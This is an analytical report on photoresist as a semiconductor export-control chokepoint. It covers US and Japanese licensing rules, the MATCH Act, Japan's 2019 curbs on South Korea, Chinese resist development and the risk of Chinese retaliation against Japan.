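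| Resist | United States to China | Japan to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Licence for every buyer | Licence for every buyer |
| ArF immersion | Licence for advanced fabs and blacklisted companies | No licence under the control list |

The American exceptions depend on the customer. Rules issued in October 2022 and revised by the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) require a licence for any American item that the seller knows will be used in production at an advanced Chinese fab. Sales to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, can also need a licence. For the chip companies in Khan's 2020 brief, that requirement included materials. The department added SMIC to the list in December 2020. These rules apply to resist that TOK ships from Oregon, but generally not to resist it ships from Japan.

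Japan controls exports through a list, which follows the Wassenaar Arrangement on EUV photoresist. The 23 items it added in 2023 were equipment. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted product when they suspect a military use, but only case by case. Japan does not generally control goods after they reach their first foreign destination. This gap is bigger for photoresist, a liquid that is easy to move, than for a lithography scanner.

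Exports can also continue under a licence requirement. Khan's 2020 brief found that American officials had historically approved most applications to export listed goods to China.

### Controlling the resist step through the track

Governments can restrict how a fab uses resist, without restricting the chemical itself, by controlling tracks, the machines that coat wafers with resist, then bake and develop it. A fab cannot do these steps evenly enough for advanced chips without a track. In 2021, Khan recommended that Japan control tracks for both EUV and ArF immersion. At the time, it controlled neither. Japan added tracks for EUV resist to its export controls in 2023, and the United States included them in its October 2023 revision.

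A track is a good target for controls for many of the same reasons as a scanner. It is a large machine with a serial number, only two Japanese firms make the advanced kind, and officials can tell where the seller installed it. Restricting tracks also leaves resist makers free to supply ordinary fabs, if those fabs already have the machines they need.

However, a ban on new tracks limits expansion and has little effect on existing production. A Chinese fab that already has an ArF immersion track can keep using it with Japanese resist. To affect that fab, Japan would have to cut off its resist supply or stop Tokyo Electron, the leading maker of tracks, from servicing the equipment.

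### A bill about machines that could reach resist

The MATCH Act, the bill that ChinaTalk analysed, is the main American attempt to close the servicing gap. It's a bill about equipment, but part of its text is much broader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version from April, tells American officials to seek two kinds of control from allies:

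1. Countrywide controls on "key chokepoint" equipment and its components. Resist is neither.
2. A presumption of denial for all "applicable items" going to listed facilities, which include advanced Chinese fabs and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment.

The bill defines an applicable item as anything that is, or can be made, subject to American export rules. That includes foreign goods with any controlled American content, and goods from a plant whose major components derive from controlled American technology. The bill doesn't mention photoresist, but read literally, the second provision could stop a Japanese company from selling ArF immersion resist to SMIC or supplying a Chinese scanner maker with resist for tests.

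Export controls would be harder to enforce on resist than on machines. McGuire explains that the United States can claim authority over practically every foreign chipmaking tool, because each one contains chips that nobody can make without American technology. Resist contains no chips, so officials would have to show, for each supplier, that the resist contained American ingredients or came from a plant that relied on American technology.

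If allies do not adopt matching controls, the bill requires the Commerce Department to extend American controls to their exports. The April text allows 240 days for diplomacy, plus a possible 60-day extension. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a November report from China's state news agency, gives the period as 150 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By late November its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by early December.

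The Dutch government is fighting the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", Xinhua reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Both outlets are Chinese state media. Khan noted in 2021 that the lithography-only option needs the cooperation of only two countries, but that the Netherlands might refuse. Khan's fallback was for the United States and Japan to control other chipmaking tools without the Dutch.

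## What withholding photoresist does: evidence from South Korea, China and Japan

Khan's comparison of resist to printer ink relies on one precedent, Japan's 2019 curbs on exports to South Korea. The two camps disagree about how fast a cutoff would hurt chipmakers, how soon they would find substitutes, and how much Japan would lose. The 2019 curbs and later events in China and Japan help test these points.

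### The 2019 curbs on South Korea

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work in the 1940s. Japan replied that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 its trade ministry, METI, announced tighter rules for exporting three materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a heat-resistant plastic for flexible displays). Japan cited national security. In the economics paper *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, Kim (2024) interprets the curbs as a way to pressure Seoul over the court ruling.

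The new rules required licences but did not ban exports. Japanese firms had been able to cover many shipments with one bulk licence. Now they had to apply for each shipment separately and tell officials who would use the product. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, cites industry sources who thought approval might take three months or more. Among photoresists, the rules covered only EUV types (Makioka and Zhang, 2023, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*). Korean fabs could buy ArF and older resists as before.

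Japan approved some resist shipments in August 2019. On 20 December, METI gave one company a bulk permit, valid for up to three years, to sell resist to one Korean customer, according to Dawn's *Japan eases export controls against South Korea* (2019). METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice on the Operation* (2023) made all three materials eligible for bulk licences again, but only from 23 March 2023. South Korea planned to withdraw its World Trade Organization complaint, Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials... South Korea "Withdraws WTO Complaint"* reported.

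### Chip production kept going

South Korea was importing $33.6 million of the three materials from Japan each month, including $26.1 million of resist, and exporting $8.4 billion of chips and display parts. From these figures, Goodman and colleagues calculated that if these shipments stopped completely, Korean exporters would lose about 250 times as much as Japanese ones.

No such stoppage happened. Makioka and Zhang found that Korean firms' domestic production increased after the curbs. Kim's import data help explain why. In the table, 1.00 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan in the 18 months before the announcement.

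| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports before | July 2019 | Average, July–December 2019 | Average, July 2019–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 1.92 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Korean buyers nearly doubled their resist imports in July, the month of the announcement, and then ran down their stocks. Two months later imports had dropped 66 percent, apparently from the July peak, which would put them at about two-thirds of the normal level. Over the full six months, Korean firms imported almost exactly as much Japanese resist as usual.

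These figures cover every kind of resist, and EUV resist was still a small part of the trade in 2019, so they mostly reflect products that Japan had not restricted. Korean firms seem to have stockpiled those products in case Japan extended the curbs. The Taipei Times reported at the time that the firms also asked Japanese suppliers to send silicon wafers and polishing slurries early. The figures can't show whether any EUV production line came close to running out of resist.

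Japan came much closer to cutting off hydrogen fluoride. According to Asia Business Daily, the Japanese producer Morita Chemical could not export it to South Korea for six months because the government gave it no permits. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the curbs cut Japan's exports of the material to South Korea by 87.9 percent. Kim's claim that Japan never enforced any restriction in practice therefore seems too strong.

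Korean chipmakers coped because they could buy it elsewhere. Imports from Taiwan rose, and the local supplier Foosung received requests to produce more. In Kim's model, a firm facing a possible ban can either stockpile or switch supplier, and its choice depends heavily on what share of the input it already buys from the threatened source. Firms that get less than half of an input from Japan switch, while those that get more than nine-tenths of it there stockpile because they have few other suppliers.

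That result supports Khan in one respect, because a real resist cutoff would probably have hurt South Korea much more than the hydrogen fluoride cutoff did. Stockpiles would only have delayed a shortage. Industry analysts told Goodman and colleagues that resist keeps for three to six months and that fabs normally hold little of it. But Japan never forced South Korea to rely on those stocks, so the episode provides no measurement of how quickly a fab would stop.

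### How long South Korea took to find substitutes

Samsung found an early substitute for resist shipped from Japan at a Belgian supplier owned by JSR, TOK's Japanese rival. It was buying six to ten months' worth of resist from this supplier, and the Japanese government had not closed that route. Belgium's share of Korean resist imports rose by about seven percentage points after the curbs, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that South Korea was replacing Japanese resist with Belgian. Kim found that Japan's resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time.

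A true Korean alternative took longer. Dongjin Semichem already supplied Samsung with resists for coarser patterns. Kwon and Kim reported in *Samsung Hwaseong plant passed final approval* that Dongjin's EUV resist passed Samsung's qualification after about two years of work, although neither company would confirm this. Jang (2023) reported in February 2023 that Dongjin was supplying EUV resist for making DRAM, the main type of computer memory. So an established resist maker with a willing customer that owned EUV scanners needed roughly three and a half years from the start of the curbs to reach production.

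Government money helped. South Korea budgeted 248.5 billion won for research into materials, parts and equipment immediately after the curbs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*. Min Gyo Koo of Seoul National University criticises the wider programme in *Securitizing high-technology industries*, arguing that ideology shaped its goals more than science did.

Japan supplied 65.4 percent of South Korea's resist imports in 2024, down from 93.2 percent in 2018, according to SemiMedia (2025). Import shares are an imperfect measure of dependence. They leave out resist that Dongjin makes in South Korea, so they could understate how far buyers have moved away from Japan. They also count resist from JSR's Belgian venture as Belgian, which could overstate the shift. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* reports that South Korea makes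 more of its general-purpose materials than before, but that its dependence on Japan rises again with each more advanced process.

TOK has responded by building more in South Korea. Cheng (2026) reported in *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea* that TOK held a completion ceremony on 15 September 2026 for a 101 billion won ($73.1 million) plant in Pyeongtaek. The cost is close to the 12 billion yen that TOK had planned to spend on a Korean factory for high-purity chemicals, so this is probably that factory and shouldn't count as new resist capacity. TOK plans to open a separate resist plant in 2030. According to TrendForce, that plant will cost 20 billion yen ($130 million), raise TOK's Korean capacity three to four times, and supply resists for chip packaging.

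TOK's plants in South Korea make supply more secure for Korean customers and let TOK keep their business. They also put more of TOK's output outside Japanese export licensing, so if Japan wanted to cut off China completely, it would need South Korea's help with more of the supply than it would have in 2019.

### Why South Korea is a poor guide to China

Japan was putting pressure on South Korea, a friendly country whose chips Japanese companies needed, and it kept granting photoresist licences. Under Khan's proposal, officials would normally refuse them, so a Chinese fab could not expect a licence after a few weeks. If the allies acted together, it could not turn to JSR in Belgium either. Korean production survived delays, but we can infer very little from that about whether Chinese production would survive a ban.

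The two cases also involve different products. A ban on China would have to rely on withholding ArF immersion resist, which Japan did not restrict for South Korea in 2019.

Substitution could go slower or faster in China than it did in South Korea. Chinese chemists have no commercial EUV scanner on which to test a resist, while Dongjin could use Samsung's. They have plenty of scanners for ArF immersion, and fabs with no other supplier would have a strong reason to let them run tests. The effort was less urgent for South Korean fabs because they could always go back to the Japanese product.

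### How far Chinese resist makers have come

CSET's 2021 survey put Chinese firms at under 5 percent of the world resist market, with no EUV resist. TrendForce, citing the Chinese-language outlet Anue, gives more recent figures that appear better, with a localisation rate of about 10 percent in 2024 and a target of 40 percent for 2026.

CSET counted Chinese firms' share of world sales, while a localisation rate is their share of what China buys, so the increase from 5 to 10 percent is not evidence that Chinese firms have doubled their position. China had about a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2020. If it used a fifth of the world's resist, meeting 10 percent of its own demand would amount to only 2 percent of the world market, and meeting 40 percent would amount to 8 percent. The 40 percent target is also poorly sourced. TrendForce took it from Asia Times, which was quoting a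 pseudonymous columnist.

Progress depends on the type of resist:

- **KrF (248 nanometres).** Chinese firms make and sell these, and one of them, Kehua, reportedly has versions for use in 45-nanometre chips. But Chinese suppliers met only about 5 percent of the country's demand for KrF resist, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as relayed by TrendForce.
- **ArF.** The same report describes China as almost entirely dependent on Japanese suppliers. A Peking University team has made resists more stable and is working from 28 nanometres towards finer nodes, but this is laboratory work, and a fab would still have to qualify any product that came out of it.
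- **EUV.** In October 2025 China issued its first standard for testing EUV resists. A standard helps researchers compare their samples. It doesn't give a fab anything to buy.

Five years after Khan wrote, China's resist makers still have weak volume sales of the types that matter most for AI chips. TrendForce likewise reports that their breakthroughs have been mainly in i-line and KrF resists. The chokepoint Khan described has lasted longer than a pessimist might have expected, but Japan has also kept selling resist to China, so Chinese fabs have had little reason to accept worse local products.

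In 2021 Shin-Etsu reportedly cited production limits and stopped some photoresist deliveries to China, after which SMIC's "efficiency" fell by 20 percent and the memory maker Yangtze Memory delivered chips late. If true, this would be the closest thing to a direct test of a resist cutoff in China. But the account is too thin to support a forecast. It comes from the same pseudonymous columnist in Asia Times, who does not explain what "efficiency" means or how long the shortage lasted.

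### The pause that nobody confirmed

On 18 and 19 November 2025, posts spread across Chinese social media claiming that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China. Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines and Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for photoresist. The rumours seemed to come from stock speculators. Shares in Anhui Guofeng, a Chinese company linked to the material, rose 46.5 percent in four trading days.

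In a second, more plausible version, from the Commercial Times report carried by TrendForce, Shin-Etsu and TOK had paused ArF resist shipments to certain Chinese fabs. But industry sources in the same report said that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited supplies to smaller customers, which people mistook for government policy. The report also put the two companies' combined share of the world market at about 80 percent. TOK puts its own share at 26.1 percent, so Shin-Etsu would need more than half of the market, which is unlikely given that there are three other large Japanese makers.

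Some coverage left out the doubts about the halt. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* cited Asia Times, which had called the claims unverified, but presented the halt as settled among industry insiders. The article also treated the naming of Canon and Nikon as a sign that the story was credible.

Neither the Japanese government nor the main suppliers had announced a halt when these reports appeared. The article carried by BCCCI, written after China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, still described photoresist curbs as an option Japan might consider. Japan therefore probably imposed no general ban. Individual companies may have delayed or rationed some orders, but the reports do not establish that TOK did.

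### What a ban would cost Japan

Lost sales are the most obvious cost. TOK's sales to China were about 49 billion yen in 2025, and a ban on advanced resist alone would put only part of that at risk. Still, some of the loss would be hard to recover. Goodman and colleagues warned that customised EUV resist might have no other buyer in the short term.

Losses from the 2019 curbs fell unevenly. Asia Business Daily reported that annual net profit dropped by 90 percent at Morita Chemical, which sent over 90 percent of its exports to South Korea. For Japan as a whole, Makioka and Zhang found no fall in production and estimated that hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6 percent. But the United States had bought only $3.8 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, compared with South Korea's $66.9 million. The increase would therefore recover about $4 million, against a loss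 of nearly $60 million in sales to South Korea.

Japan could also lose customers for good. In August 2019 a source at a Japanese materials supplier told the Taipei Times that the Korean reaction would "hit us like a body blow". Samsung had already stepped up its testing of non-Japanese resists, even though Japan was still approving shipments. In China, the mere possibility of a ban has raised share prices. Cao, Zhang and Pan reported in *Tech war* that shares in two Chinese makers of light-sensitive and electronic chemicals rose 20 percent in a day when Tokyo was considering its response to an earlier round of American controls. Higher share prices make it easier to raise money for the long and unprofitable work of learning the chemistry.

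Chinese state media make the same argument with more confidence. An expert quoted by the Global Times said that Japan's earlier equipment controls had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own equipment and materials, and were backfiring on Japanese industry. China has an interest in persuading Japan of this. The slow progress in ArF resist suggests that a strong motive is far from enough to replace Japanese suppliers, at least while Chinese fabs can still buy from them.

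Retaliation could cost Japan far more than lost resist sales. More than 70 percent of Japan's rare earths still come from China, according to The Star's *Japan calls for 'smooth' trade after reports of China snags* (2026). Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated that a one-year Chinese ban would cost the Japanese economy about 2.6 trillion yen ($16.6 billion), the Inquirer reported. That is more than five times the worldwide sales of semiconductor resist in 2025. Resist makers would bear only part of the cost, and much of the rest would fall on carmakers and electronics companies that had no say in the decision.

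Japan's chemical industry is itself vulnerable to export controls. Its makers of high-purity hydrogen fluoride have increasingly bought crude material from China and refined it, so a Chinese export ban could leave them short of raw material. Eiki Tagami warns more generally in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain* that foreign controls on critical minerals could disrupt Japan's production of semiconductor materials, and that few companies could deal with this alone.

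China has already taken several steps against Japan. In June 2026 it placed 20 Japanese entities on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). On 8 September it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on wafers, to pay cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent. The measure is provisional while China investigates whether Japanese firms sold the gas too cheaply (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures*, 2026). Shin-Etsu, one of the companies affected, also makes photoresist.

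These measures arose from a wider dispute that began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces. China has penalized Japan even though Japan has not announced any resist controls, which somewhat weakens the case for restraint. But China could still go further. Its commerce ministry said in January that the dual-use ban would not affect civilian trade, according to The Star. A resist ban on ordinary Chinese fabs would give Beijing a reason to drop that exemption.

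The risk of retaliation is another reason for Japan to hold a resist ban in reserve. China supplied roughly 90 percent of Japan's rare earths in 2010, according to Asia Times, and some fifteen years of diversifying have reduced China's leverage without ending it. China might likewise remain dependent on Japanese resist for years after a ban, but Japan would face retaliation for as long as the ban lasted.
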